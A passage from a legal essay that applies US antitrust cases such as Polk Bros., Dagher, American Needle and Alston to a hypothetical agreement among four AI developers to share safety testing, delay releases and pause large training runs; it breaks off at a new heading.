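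Under this decision, ancillarity is a defense, so defendants must raise and support it. Plaintiffs who allege an agreement between competitors do not have to explain in their complaint why it is not ancillary. Maatman and McConnell, in *Seventh Circuit Breathes New Life Into Ex-Workers' Antitrust Wage-Suppression Class Action Battle*, expect that deciding whether a restraint is ancillary could take further evidence, economic analysis and possibly a trial. Judge Kenneth Ripple's concurring opinion gave defendants more hope. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2023) reads it as suggesting that a restraint's scope and duration could make much of that analysis unnecessary.

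Sweat argues in a student note that Easterbrook's opinion in *Deslandes v. McDonald's* contradicted his own opinion in *Polk Bros.* The two are in some tension, because a court could decide whether a restraint "arguably" helped a venture without much evidence. But the cases' different procedural stages explain much of this. In *Polk Bros.* a magistrate had held a hearing and made extensive findings before the appeal, while in *Deslandes* the court had only a complaint. *Aya* and *Elizabeth Place* were also decided after the parties had gathered evidence, at summary judgment and before any trial.

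Four AI developers therefore could not rely on the venture's charter to get a case dismissed early. They would probably have to hand over internal documents and explain each limit separately. Since the third step concerns the time of adoption, records from the founding negotiations would be especially valuable. A memo in which one developer refuses to submit its model unless the others accept clause 1 would help the defense, while one that welcomes two months without a rival's release would hurt it.

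### Clause 1: confidential findings

The example venture appears to pass the first step because it tests models and carries out research, services its members could not easily provide for one another without a common body. The next question is what the venture could not do without each limit.

Clause 1 forbids members to use the venture's confidential findings to build capabilities. Without it, a developer would be reluctant to submit an unreleased model. If the venture found that one member's model was unusually good at planning chemical syntheses, and traced this to a new training method, the other three members could copy the method without having paid to develop it. Members would then probably submit only old models or withhold technical details, which would make the tests less useful.

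This is close to Easterbrook's example of the salesman with his customer lists, and to the situation of the agents who used Atlas's services for their own trade. Clause 1 would probably pass even in a court that applies "reasonably necessary" strictly. It also restricts the members little, because they would not have seen one another's secrets without the venture.

But the clause as drafted is too broad, because it covers all the venture's confidential findings, including what a member learns about its own model. A developer that corrects a weakness in its own training method takes nothing from the others, so forbidding the correction does not prevent free riding. Under Bork's rule, that part of the clause would not be ancillary unless the members could give another reason for it. They might argue that the venture uses secret test questions and that a developer who trained on them would make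 later tests meaningless. That would justify a ban only on training with the questions, not on every improvement that follows from the results.

The free-riding argument is also weak for research that all four members pay for, because no member is free-riding if each may use the results equally. The members would need to exempt this research or explain why using it for capabilities would harm the venture.

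### Clause 2: no release during testing

Clause 2, which delays release for up to 60 days while the venture tests a model, is harder to defend because the venture could test a model that is already on sale. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2025 when they tested each other's public models, and a plaintiff would cite this as proof that joint testing does not require delaying a release.

The members could answer that testing before release is a different service from testing afterwards. A test can prevent harm only if its result arrives before people can misuse the model, and a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot take it back. They could also point to free riding. A developer might advertise that it belongs to a respected testing body and still release its model before the results arrive, while the others wait. Its customers would believe they were buying a tested model,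 and the reputation of the venture, which all four members fund, would suffer.

The first answer is partly circular. If the members define their project as "testing models before release", a delay in release becomes necessary by definition. Parties could justify almost any restraint by including it in the project's description. A court would probably want to know what the earlier test adds, such as whether it finds faults that developers then repair before customers encounter them, or whether business customers will pay more for a model that has passed. Either benefit would resemble the better service that justified Atlas's policy.

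Clause 2 would probably be ancillary under the Sixth Circuit's "plausibly related" standard. It has a fair chance under "reasonably necessary" if the members can justify the number of days. The clause applies only while the venture is testing, so a test that takes 25 days delays release by 25 days. If tests usually take three weeks, a 60-day maximum would be hard to explain except as room for unusual cases.

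The members' control of the venture is also a problem, because three of them might gain from slow tests of the fourth member's model, especially if it is better than theirs. The clause would be easier to defend if independent staff set the timetable by published rules and if small changes to the model did not restart the 60 days.

### Market share: 6% and 80%

The four members' 80% share of revenue from frontier models does not by itself prevent their restraints from being ancillary. In the Supreme Court's *Broadcast Music* decision (1979), which Bork discusses, two organizations sold joint licenses to perform music, and one of them held the rights to most of the music in greatest demand. The Court still refused to condemn the licenses per se and sent the case back for analysis under the rule of reason. The defendants in *Elizabeth Place* also avoided the per se rule, even though the plaintiff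 described them as dominant.

But the members could not argue that their market share is small, which is what made *Rothery* an easy case. If Atlas and its agents had cut their business in half, the market would have lost 3% of its supply, which hundreds of other companies could have replaced. If the four developers did the same, the market would lose 40%, and the outsiders would have to triple their output to replace it. Bork inferred that a restraint must be about efficiency if the parties are too small to gain from anything else, and that inference does not work for a group this large.

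In a footnote about allowable size, Bork compared Atlas's network to a merger and measured the market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of all the companies' market shares. The moving industry scored about 520, and the government's guidelines at the time called a market highly concentrated above 1,800. If the four developers merged, their combined share alone would contribute 6,400. The comparison is too harsh on the venture, since its members still compete on price and for customers, and Bork noted that merger law is stricter than the rule of reason. But it shows that even the opinion most favorable to ancillary restraints gives little support to a venture that includes most of a market. Easterbrook made a similar exception in *Polk Bros.* for restraints that bring a large market share under one firm's control.

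The 80% figure would also help a plaintiff at the first stage of the rule of reason, where Aya failed. Proskauer's *Aya Healthcare Servs. v. AMN Healthcare, Inc.* (2021) reports that Aya could not raise a genuine factual dispute about AMN's market power. A customer suing the four developers would have much stronger evidence of market power. The developers would presumably argue that the market is wider than frontier models, because many customers could manage with cheaper, less capable ones. If a court accepted that wider market, the developers' share of it would be lower than 80%.

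A large market share matters much less for clause 1 than for clause 2. If members cannot copy secrets that they saw only through the venture, customers are hardly worse off than if the venture did not exist. Clause 2, however, keeps finished products from customers. Suppose each member releases a new model every 120 days and every test delays the release by the full 60 days. Members would still release models as often, but each would arrive two months late, so half the time customers would be using a model one generation older than they otherwise would. If four companies with most of the market agree to that delay, a plaintiff can argue that the delay is direct evidence of harm. The developers would then have to prove a procompetitive benefit, and could still lose if a less restrictive arrangement would achieve it.

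## Texaco v. Dagher (2006): decisions about a joint venture's own output

The limits in *Polk Bros.* and *Rothery* applied to business that the parties did separately. But a joint venture may also sell something of its own, and then its owners, who may be rivals, must decide together how much to make and what to charge. The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with such decisions in cases about music licenses, televised football and gasoline. In the gasoline case, *Texaco Inc. v. Dagher* (2006), it held that a lawful venture that has combined its owners' businesses may price its own products without facing the per se rule. This would help a venture that trains an AI model itself, but would do much less for one meant to slow its members' own training.

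### A license for every song

Anyone who performs copyrighted music for profit needs the owner's permission. A broadcaster might have to get it from tens of thousands of composers and publishers, so most broadcasters bought blanket licenses instead. ASCAP, a society founded by composers, offered three million compositions, and its competitor BMI offered another million. A blanket license let a broadcaster play anything in the society's collection as often as it liked, usually for a flat sum or a percentage of its revenue. CBS, a television network that had held licenses from both societies since the late 1940s, later sued them for price fixing.

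CBS had a plausible case, because composers who might have competed on price had let one seller set a single fee for all of them. The appeals court held the license illegal per se, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979). Citing Taft's opinion in *Addyston Pipe*, Justice Byron White wrote that two partners who set the price of their services are literally fixing a price but do not violate the Sherman Act per se. The Court therefore could not decide the case just by calling the license price fixing, and had to look at what the composers were doing together.

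White concluded that the societies were selling something no composer could sell alone. A composer could license her own songs, but she could not give a broadcaster immediate access to millions of others without separate negotiations. Few composers could afford to watch for unlicensed performances, and the societies did this for all of them. White called the blanket license "to some extent, a different product", with the individual songs as its "raw material", and its seller had to set a price for it.

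The composers also remained free to license their songs individually. A court decree settling a government lawsuit preserved this right for ASCAP's members, and the trial judge found that nothing prevented CBS from seeking licenses from them directly. White counted this freedom in the societies' favor, but he did not declare the blanket license lawful. He noted that a national network might need it less than a small radio station would, and the lower court still had to assess it under the rule of reason.

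### A ceiling on televised football

Five years later, in *Board of Regents*, the NCAA relied on *Broadcast Music* to defend its television plan for college football. Its lawyer, Frank Easterbrook, wrote *Polk Bros.* as a judge the following year. Under the plan, no college could appear on television more than six times in two years. Two networks, ABC and CBS, bought the games at roughly standard fees. When a group of colleges with major football programs signed a more generous contract with NBC, the NCAA announced that it would discipline any college that took part. The universities of Oklahoma and Georgia sued.

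The U.S. Supreme Court did not apply the per se rule to the plan because teams must cooperate to have games to sell. That cooperation covered the rules of play and also the requirements that players attend class and go unpaid, which in the Court's view made college football a different product from the professional game. A college that adopted such requirements on its own might soon stop winning, so only a mutual agreement could preserve them.

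This passage offers only limited support to AI developers who say that none of them can slow down alone, because the Court was explaining why it would consider the NCAA's justifications and had not yet accepted any of them. The reasoning also depends on the fact that a football team has nothing to sell without an opponent, whereas a developer can train and sell a model even if it has no competitors. The argument fits a shared safety rating better, since customers can compare models only if developers accept the same tests.

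The Court struck down the NCAA's television plan because college football could be produced without it. Each college still sold its own games, rather than the NCAA selling them as a package, but the plan capped the number of games and the fees hardly varied. The trial judge described one weekend in 1981, under an earlier version of the plan, when more than 200 stations showed Oklahoma against Southern California and only four showed The Citadel against Appalachian State, yet all four teams received the same amount.

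The trial judge also found that colleges would have televised many more games without the plan. This made *Broadcast Music* a poor precedent for the NCAA, because the music societies had not limited how much music anyone could sell. "Here production has been limited, not enhanced," the Court wrote. It added in a footnote that the members' freedom to increase their own output is central to judging a joint venture.

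The NCAA also argued that televised games would draw spectators away from stadiums. The Court found no current evidence for this and objected to the argument in principle, because the NCAA was assuming that live games would lose a fair competition with televised ones. An association cannot defend a limit on competition by saying that its product would not survive without the limit.

### Two brands at one price

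Texaco and Shell combined their businesses much more fully than the composers or the colleges had. In 1998 they moved their American gasoline refining and marketing into two joint ventures, Equilon in the west and Motiva in the east, where Saudi Refining was a third partner. The ventures received 12 refineries, 107 terminals, more than 24,000 miles of pipeline and about 24,000 employees. Shell owned 56% of Equilon and Texaco 44%. The U.S. Department of Justice, which supported the companies in the Supreme Court, explained that the owners divided profits in a fixed ratio based on the assets they had contributed. Shell therefore gained nothing if a driver chose Shell gasoline over Texaco's.

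The ventures kept both brands, each with its own additives, advertising and target customers. But one person at each venture set a single price for the two brands in every sales area. Between September 1998 and February 1999, while crude oil fell from $12 to $10 a barrel, Equilon raised its gasoline prices by 40 cents a gallon in Los Angeles and by 30 cents in Seattle and Portland. Service station owners sued on behalf of a class of about 23,000. They argued that the single price was illegal per se, or at least on a quick look, and expressly gave up any claim under the full rule of reason. This meant they did not have to prove market power, but they had no other claim if both theories failed.

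The service station owners won in the Ninth Circuit by two votes to one. In *Dagher v. Saudi Refining Inc*, Judge Reinhardt (2004) accepted that a joint venture must be able to price its products, but asked why two brands had to cost the same. The companies had predicted savings of up to $800 million a year, but an executive testified that these had "nothing to do with pricing". Reinhardt held that the single price could be a naked restraint unless it was reasonably necessary to the ventures' legitimate aims, and that the companies had not yet shown that it was. Otherwise, he warned, any group of rivals could set up a joint venture as a front for fixing prices. Coca-Cola and Pepsi, for example, could not use joint research on new flavors to justify a minimum price for all soda.

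In that example, though, Coca-Cola and Pepsi would still be selling their own drinks. Texaco and Shell no longer had any American gasoline business of their own, and Judge Ferdinand Fernandez, who dissented, thought this decided the case. Equilon owned the refineries and the gasoline, and it had set a price for what it sold, as any business does. He compared the majority's version of a joint venture to a manticore, a mythical beast with a scorpion's tail, because it would look like a business but expose its owners to liability for acting like one.

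The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with Fernandez, 8–0. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that Texaco and Shell took part in the western gasoline market as "investors, not competitors". The station owners had apparently conceded that Equilon could have sold all its gasoline under one brand at one price, and Thomas saw no reason why keeping two brands should make a single price illegal.

Thomas also thought Reinhardt had used the wrong test. The ancillary restraints doctrine applies to limits that a venture places on "nonventure activities", meaning its owners' business outside the venture. The price of Equilon's gasoline was part of the "core activity of the joint venture itself", so Equilon did not have to show that charging the same for both brands was necessary. Thomas added that the price would have passed the ancillary test anyway, since it was clearly ancillary to the sale of Equilon's own products.

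### What the Court assumed

The decision depends on the Court's presumption that Equilon was lawful. The Federal Trade Commission and four state attorneys general had approved the venture after requiring the companies to sell some assets, and nobody claimed it was a sham. A plaintiff who challenged the venture's creation would have had to prove under the rule of reason that it harmed competition. The station owners could have challenged the single price under the same rule, but they had given up that claim.

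Since there was no such claim, the Court did not need to decide the companies' broader argument that Section 1 does not apply to joint ventures at all. In *American Needle* (2010), it returned to the question of when partners count as one firm. Thomas also did not discuss Texaco and Shell's promises not to compete with the ventures, although these restricted what the owners could do outside them.

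*Dagher* also left in place an older case, *Citizen Publishing* (1969). Two daily newspapers in Tucson had moved their printing, distribution and advertising into a joint company, while each kept its own newsroom. The Supreme Court condemned their joint prices and their agreement not to compete. Reinhardt had considered the arrangement similar to Equilon. Fernandez answered that the newspapers still produced the news themselves, and had set the prices themselves instead of leaving this to the joint company. Thomas cited the case as an example of the ancillary restraints doctrine. This suggests that owners who pool only part of a business cannot count on the treatment Equilon received.

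The Court in *Dagher* said little more about where a venture's core activity ends. The price of gasoline that Equilon refined and sold was an easy case. It is harder to say what counts as core when the owners keep assets they could still use to compete.

### Baseball's trademarks

Sonia Sotomayor, then a judge on the Second Circuit, dealt with such a case in *Major League Baseball Properties v. Salvino* (2008). The baseball clubs had agreed to license their names and logos almost exclusively through a joint company, Major League Baseball Properties, and to share its profits equally. Salvino, a maker of sports collectibles, called this price fixing. The majority disagreed, partly because it saw the agreement as being about sharing profits, not about price.

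Sotomayor voted for the same result but thought this reasoning was dangerous. If it were right, competitors could make a joint venture the only seller of their products and charge what a monopolist would, as long as no contract specified a price. She gave the example of a cap that costs $10 to make and has two possible buyers, one willing to pay $15 and the other $12. If the joint company charges a license fee of 20% of the price, the cap sells for $12.50 and only the first buyer buys it. A club that set its own fee could choose 15%. The cap would then sell for $11.76, both would buy it, and the club would collect about $3.50 in fees instead of $2.50.

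A court might have stretched *Dagher* to cover all of this, since the licenses were the joint company's own product. Sotomayor instead applied the ancillary restraints doctrine to the clubs' promises. The clubs still had trademarks they could have licensed themselves, but they had agreed not to. She considered this exclusivity the most important difference from *Broadcast Music*, where the composers remained free to license their own work.

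The clubs' promises passed Sotomayor's test. The joint company lowered the cost of selling licenses and stopping unauthorized use, and it let manufacturers get the rights to several clubs in one place. Without the promises, a club might have profited from the league's and other clubs' promotion while doing little itself. Salvino's own expert could not say, without further research, whether there would be more or fewer licenses if the clubs sold separately. She therefore applied the rule of reason, and Salvino lost because it had no evidence of harm to the market.

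Her opinion is a concurrence, so it does not bind other courts. But it draws a usable line between what a venture does with its own product and what its owners promise not to do with theirs. Only the owners' promises have to pass the test from *Polk Bros.* and *Rothery*.

### If the venture trained a model of its own

Suppose the four developers change the example venture so that it trains and sells its own frontier model as well as testing the members' models. Each member contributes a quarter of the money and computing, and continues to train and sell its own models. The venture's board then decides to train the venture's model in stages, with safety tests after each, so the work takes 12 months instead of six.

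Because this is a decision about the venture's own product, *Dagher* gives the board a good argument that the per se rule does not apply. The case was about price, but deciding how much to produce and when is just as much a part of running a business. The board would also not have to prove at this stage that the delay was necessary, or that antitrust law accepts safety as a justification. Equilon won even though the Ninth Circuit had found no good explanation for its single price.

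The venture's position is still weaker than Equilon's, because its owners remain competitors in the market where it sells. If the slower schedule costs the venture $100 million in profit, each of its four members loses $25 million. But if each member also earns an extra $40 million because its own model faces less competition in the meantime, each comes out $15 million ahead. Equilon's owners could not have gained this way, since they had no other gasoline to sell in the western states. A plaintiff could use these figures to argue that the members set the schedule as competitors rather than as investors. The members' best reply, based on *Broadcast Music*, is that their venture adds a model to the market and leaves each of them free to build others, so customers have more to choose from even if the extra model arrives late.

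That reply fails once the members also sign clause 4, the 12-month limit on the size of their own training runs. They carry out those runs on their own computers, at their own expense, and keep the profits. These are nonventure activities in Thomas's sense, so the ancillary restraints doctrine applies in full. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed at an earlier stage of *Dagher*, notes that Texaco and Shell still competed in producing crude oil, in foreign markets, and in chemicals and aviation fuel. Nothing in the Supreme Court's opinion suggests that Equilon's board could have told Shell how much crude oil to pump. Clause 4 is closer to the plan in *Board of Regents*, where each college kept selling its own games under a common ceiling.

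The members could not avoid this by stating in the charter that the venture's business is to set a safe pace for frontier training. A core activity is something the venture itself does, such as refining gasoline or licensing music. The original example venture's core activities are testing and research, so its board may decide how many models to test, how thoroughly, and for what fee. But clause 2 determines when a member may sell its own model, and clause 3 determines when it must stop developing one. Both still restrict the members' separate businesses, even though the venture's tests trigger them.

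The developers could come within *Dagher* only by doing what Texaco and Shell did. They would hand over all their frontier training to the venture, stop training such models themselves, and perhaps sell the venture's model under four different names. If that venture were lawful, its board could set one training schedule for all of them, and even one price. But regulators made Texaco and Shell sell assets before they could go ahead, even though the two companies together had 15% of national gasoline sales and Equilon had a little over 25% on the West Coast. The four developers have 80% of their market. Combining their training would be close to a merger, and a court could not simply presume it was lawful in the way the Supreme Court presumed Equilon was.

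## American Needle (2010): when partners count as one firm

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, and a company cannot make an agreement with itself. If the four developers combined so completely that courts regarded them as one firm, they could slow their training by an ordinary management decision. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that a company and its wholly owned subsidiary count as one firm, and in 2010 that National Football League (NFL) teams did not when they licensed their logos.

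### A parent and its subsidiary

In 1972 Copperweld bought Regal Tube, a Chicago maker of steel tubing, from Lear Siegler, which had run it as a division. Copperweld turned Regal into a separate company that it wholly owned. Regal's former president, David Grohne, was meanwhile founding a competitor, Independence Tube, which ordered a tubing mill from Yoder. Copperweld wrote to Yoder, threatening to protect its rights under the purchase agreement, and Yoder canceled the order within two days. Independence found another supplier but opened nine months late.

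Independence sued, and a jury found that Copperweld and its subsidiary Regal had conspired against it. The damages of about $2.5 million were trebled to $7.5 million. But the jury cleared Yoder, which left only Copperweld and Regal as conspirators. In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), the Supreme Court held, 5–3, that the company and its own subsidiary could not conspire with each other.

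Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that the officers of a single company do not violate Section 1 by agreeing on its plans, because they are not pursuing separate economic interests. The same is true of a company and its divisions. Burger saw no reason to treat a wholly owned subsidiary differently, since it acts for the benefit of its only shareholder, which can take full control at any moment. He compared parent and subsidiary to a team of horses with a single driver. Regal had spent four years as a division of Lear Siegler, and nothing suggested that it became a greater threat to competition when Copperweld made it a subsidiary.

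Burger admitted that this leaves a gap in the Act. One large firm can restrain trade just as much as two smaller ones acting together, yet Section 1 covers only joint action. He thought Congress had left the gap on purpose, because firms would compete less vigorously if judges could review every internal decision. Other laws partly fill the gap. One company's purchase of another can be challenged under Section 1 and under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main merger statute. The combined company remains subject to Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits monopolization, and to the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair methods of competition.

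*Copperweld* covers only wholly owned subsidiaries. The Court declined to say what happens when a parent owns less, so the decision does not directly help a venture with four owners.

### Thirty-two teams and one hat license

Each of the NFL's 32 teams has its own owner, name and logo. Until 1963 the teams also made their own deals with makers of caps and jerseys. They then formed a company, NFL Properties, to license their logos jointly. They gave most of the income to charity or shared it equally. NFL Properties licensed several manufacturers until December 2000, when the teams voted to allow exclusive licenses. Reebok got a ten-year exclusive license for headwear. American Needle, which had made hats under an earlier license, could not renew it and sued.

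The NFL answered that the league, the teams and NFL Properties were a single enterprise, at least when they licensed logos. The trial judge and the Seventh Circuit agreed. The appeals court reasoned that because no team can produce a football game alone, the teams also acted as one when they promoted football by selling hats.

The NFL lost unanimously in the Supreme Court's *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010). Justice John Paul Stevens, who had dissented in *Copperweld*, wrote the opinion. He asked whether the agreement joined "independent centers of decisionmaking" that competed or could compete with one another. The number of legal entities does not decide that question. Lindsay notes in *American Needle Ten Years Later* (2019) that the case was the converse of earlier ones such as *Copperweld*, where the Court found a single decision-maker behind two companies. Here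 it found many behind one company, NFL Properties.

To a hat maker, the New Orleans Saints and the Indianapolis Colts are competing suppliers of logos. Stevens thought it a closer question whether decisions by NFL Properties counted as agreements among the teams, because it had its own management and the teams shared most of its income equally. He concluded that they did, because the teams still owned their logos and controlled NFL Properties, and each voted partly with its own profits in mind. He relied on *Sealy* (1967), in which mattress makers controlled the company that licensed the Sealy brand to them and used that company to assign each of them a territory.

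AI developers might repeat some of the NFL's other arguments. The teams said they had to cooperate, and the developers would likewise say that none of them can slow down alone. Stevens answered that a nut is useless without a bolt, but Section 1 still covers an agreement between nut makers and bolt makers. A need to cooperate may justify an agreement, but the parties have still made one. The teams also said they shared an interest in the league's success, and Stevens replied that members of every cartel have interests in common. By the same reasoning, a shared wish to avoid a catastrophe would not make four developers one firm.

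Stevens added that a joint venture with a single management is generally a better way to run a cartel because it lowers the risk that a member will defect. A jointly run training facility would likewise make it hard for developers to cheat on a pause, but a plaintiff could cite this remark against them.

### What the ruling left open

The Court decided only that Section 1 applied, and sent the case back for a decision under the rule of reason on whether the Reebok license was lawful. Stevens wrote that agreements the teams need in order to play at all, such as a schedule of games, would probably survive that review, and that a judge might be able to approve them "in the twinkling of an eye". He also accepted that keeping the teams evenly matched is a legitimate aim, but he doubted that they had to sell hats together in order to play football. He left it to the lower courts to decide how much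 weight the league's reasons deserved.

The Court also left open a test that the federal government had proposed. Kagan, Varney and colleagues, in *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner*, argued that partners in a venture should count as one firm when two conditions hold:

1. They have effectively merged the relevant part of their businesses, so that they no longer compete in it and could not readily do so.
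2. The decision in question does not significantly affect competition between them in anything they have not merged.

The NFL acts as one firm under this test when it hires referees, because the teams do not compete to supply them, but a rule against hiring away one another's coaches would be an agreement between competitors. The test also fits *Dagher*, the case about pricing by a lawful venture, because Texaco and Shell had stopped competing in American gasoline and nobody showed that the venture's price affected their other businesses. But Kagan and colleagues conceded that the Court did not need to describe Texaco and Shell as a single firm to decide the case.

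Stevens saw no need to adopt or reject the test because he thought the NFL would fail it anyway, since the teams could go back to licensing their own logos whenever they liked. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that some joint venture decisions may still count as one firm's, but that the protected area is unclear and perhaps narrow. Companies have no current federal guidelines on this. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), the two agencies began a public inquiry in February 2026 into what should replace their withdrawn collaboration guidelines.

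### A shared evaluation body

The example venture involves little integration. A court that adopted the government's test might treat the venture's choices of staff and test methods as one firm's decisions, like the NFL's hiring of referees. But clauses 2 to 4 restrict a business that the members have not merged, and in that business they remain independent centers of decision-making.

Having the venture's board order a member to stop training would do little to avoid Section 1, because NFL Properties and Sealy were separate companies too. Independent directors would help somewhat, since Stevens thought it significant that the teams controlled NFL Properties. But the four developers would still have agreed with one another to obey those directors, and Section 1 would cover that agreement.

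### A pool of computing, and the criticism of Stargate

Suppose the developers also build a joint data center that supplies a third of the computing they use for training. They could probably choose its site and electricity suppliers without much antitrust risk. But a cap on the size of any training run there would restrict the models they later sell in competition with one another. They also run their own data centers, so they have not fully merged even their supply of computing.

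The pool could slow training even without a cap. Kagan and colleagues warned that a venture which supplies its own members can support a cartel by overcharging them. Suppose four members own the joint center equally, and it charges them $15 for an hour of computing that costs $10 to provide. A member that buys an hour gets back $1.25 of the $5 profit, so the hour costs it $13.75. Each member therefore has less reason to train and will buy fewer hours than it would at $10, even if all four use the center equally and get the whole overcharge back as profit.

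Pooled computing has already drawn an antitrust critique, even in a venture meant to expand computing capacity. In January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion venture to build data centers. Its shareholders are OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX, and its technology partners include Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip designer Arm. Madhavi Singh, a researcher at Yale Law School, argues that the venture could violate the Clayton Act and the Sherman Act, as Tully reports in *AI rivals like OpenAI, Nvidia, and Oracle are collaborating to build ‘Stargate’* (2025).

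Singh sees plenty of competition in AI models and applications but little in the chips and cloud computing beneath them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have 70% of cloud services, and Nvidia has at least 80% of the market for the graphics chips that train models. Oracle used to put pressure on Microsoft with lower cloud prices, and Singh fears that the two will charge similar prices as partners in Stargate. Microsoft might also stop trying to compete with Nvidia and Arm in chips. Arm, Nvidia and Microsoft now decide separately which chips to design, and in Singh's view Stargate deprives the market of what *American Needle* calls independent centers of decision-making.

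So far this is mostly a prediction. Tully notes that the partners still seem to be competing for one another's business, and that OpenAI went into data centers to depend less on a few huge customers, especially Microsoft, that want to push its prices down. The partners have also disclosed little about who owns and governs the venture, so it is hard to tell how much they have merged. No regulator had challenged Stargate by late 2025, and Singh was almost alone in criticizing it on these grounds. But Singh's argument requires only that companies which would otherwise compete might stop doing so once they are partners, even if they never promise to produce less. A venture that rationed computing would be easier to challenge, because the plaintiff could point to the limit itself.

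### One venture for all frontier training

Suppose the developers move all their frontier training into one venture, whose board decides how fast to train. Section 1 might then no longer apply to the board's decisions about pace, depending on how much the members keep outside the venture.

If the developers only lend their researchers and computing to the venture for 12 months, they remain potential competitors. Each could take its people back and start training, just as an NFL team could resume licensing its own logo, and the promise not to do so is an agreement that Section 1 covers. A temporary venture is attractive for a pause because the developers presumably want to compete again when it ends, but being able to leave easily weakens their argument that they have become one firm.

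The argument is stronger if the four developers permanently transfer their training businesses to the venture and take its profits in fixed shares, which would meet the first condition of the government's test. The second condition is still a problem if each developer sells the venture's models under its own name and at its own price. A slower schedule would then weaken competition between them, because all four would go without a better product at the same time and none would have to fear that another was about to launch one. Texaco and Shell avoided this problem because their ventures both refined and sold the gasoline. The developers would be safest if they combined their sales too, but they would then have merged nearly everything that makes them frontier developers.

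If OpenAI honored its charter promise by contributing its staff to another developer's project, but the two companies kept separate owners and profits, a court would probably treat them as two centers of decision-making.

### A full merger and Section 7

After a full merger, *Copperweld* would clearly apply. The combined company could adopt clause 4, the 12-month limit on the size of training runs, as an internal policy, and Section 1 would not apply to it. Section 2 covers a single firm's conduct only when the firm monopolizes or threatens to. A slower training schedule would be unlikely to help the company gain or keep a monopoly, because it gives the outsiders time to catch up.

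The merger itself would face much closer review. Section 7 prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly, so a plaintiff can win before any harm has occurred. The agencies currently use the 2023 Merger Guidelines. After the change of administration, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission kept them in force in a memo to staff (Ferguson, *Merger Guidelines*, 2025), and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) describes them as still guiding merger review.

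The agencies measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, as Bork did in *Rothery*. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, they presume that a merger is harmful if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points. Suppose the four members have 25%, 20%, 20% and 15% of the revenue from frontier models, and four outsiders have 5% each. The index is then:

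- Before the merger: 25² + 20² + 20² + 15² + (4 × 5²) = 1,750
- After the merger: 80² + (4 × 5²) = 6,500

The increase is 4,750 points, more than 47 times the amount the guidelines allow in a highly concentrated market. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that a merger that reduces seven roughly equal companies to six also exceeds the thresholds. Smaller combinations of the developers would also have trouble. A merger of two companies raises the index by twice the product of their shares, so if only the members with 20% and 15% merged, it would rise by 600 points to 2,350.

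The companies could try to rebut the presumption, perhaps by arguing that the market includes cheaper models or that a lead in AI lasts only months. But they would have to defend more than a slower pace, because a merger would also end the competition on price, service and the quality of smaller models that clause 4 preserves. The merger would therefore be worse for customers than the agreement it replaces, although Section 1 would no longer cover the combined company's decisions about training.

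The developers' reasons for merging could also hurt them. Burger noted in *Copperweld* that acquisitions can violate Section 1, especially when later conduct reveals an anticompetitive purpose. He cited *Northern Securities* (1904), where the Supreme Court condemned a holding company that existed only to suppress competition between the railroads it controlled. Developers who announced that they were merging to stop racing one another would give a plaintiff similar evidence, even if their concern for safety was sincere.

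Government support might make a challenge by the federal government less likely, as Singh expects for Stargate, which had the president's backing from the start. But state governments can also challenge mergers under federal law, as Chambers notes, and they may not share the president's view.

A regulator might also approve the merger on condition that the developers sell part of the combined business, as regulators required of Texaco and Shell. This is the usual remedy, but it would work against a pause because the buyer would acquire models, researchers and computing power, and would be free to train as fast as it liked.

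## NCAA v. Alston (2021): which justifications count and how closely a limit must fit them

Even if the per se rule doesn't apply, the developers' agreement must still pass the rule of reason. If a plaintiff shows that the agreement harms competition, the developers must offer a justification that antitrust law recognizes. The plaintiff can still win by proving that a much less restrictive limit would bring the same benefit. In 1978, the Supreme Court refused to let engineers defend a limit on price competition on public safety grounds. In Alston, a 2021 case about college athletes, the Court reaffirmed that position and explained how closely a limit must fit its purpose.

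### The engineers' ban on bidding

The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members, of whom about 12,000 were consulting engineers. From 1964 its code of ethics barred them from giving a client any price information that would let the client compare engineers. The client had to choose one engineer by background and reputation before the two could discuss a fee. An engineer whose client insisted on bids had to withdraw.

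The federal government sued in 1972. The Society answered that an engineer who wins a job on price will put less effort into the design, and that giving work to the lowest bidder would endanger the public. The trial judge ruled the ban on competitive bidding illegal without deciding whether such bidding had ever made a structure unsafe.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the judge did not need to decide this. Justice Stevens wrote that, despite its name, the rule of reason does not admit every reasonable argument for a restraint. Courts applying it consider only how the restraint affects competition. Stevens called the Society's defense "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The defense confirmed the harm, because the ban could protect the public only by keeping fees up.

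Stevens was willing to assume that competition leads some suppliers to sell defective products. But Congress had decided that competition generally improves quality and safety as well as price, and courts may not reopen that decision for one trade. Engineers' mistakes can kill people, but so can defective cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts. He thought an exception for dangerous products would practically repeal the statute. An industry that considers itself special must ask Congress for an exemption.

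The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reaffirmed all of this in *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston* (2021). Justice Neil Gorsuch cited the engineers' case and one in which criminal defense lawyers had refused court appointments until the government paid them more. The Court had held that the lawyers' social reasons did not make their boycott any less unlawful. Gorsuch added that Congress does grant antitrust exemptions, for example to farm cooperatives, insurers and newspapers with joint operating agreements.

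The simplest defense of clause 4, the 12-month limit on the size of training runs, is that a race to train larger models is dangerous. This is the engineers' argument applied to a greater danger. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different in kind, because its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought anything from a developer. He thinks a court might be more receptive to a monitored pause triggered by a test result. But Stevens reasoned that only Congress may decide that competition is too dangerous. That reasoning applies however large the danger is, and a trial judge would have to follow it.

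### Safety as quality, or as the cure for a market failure

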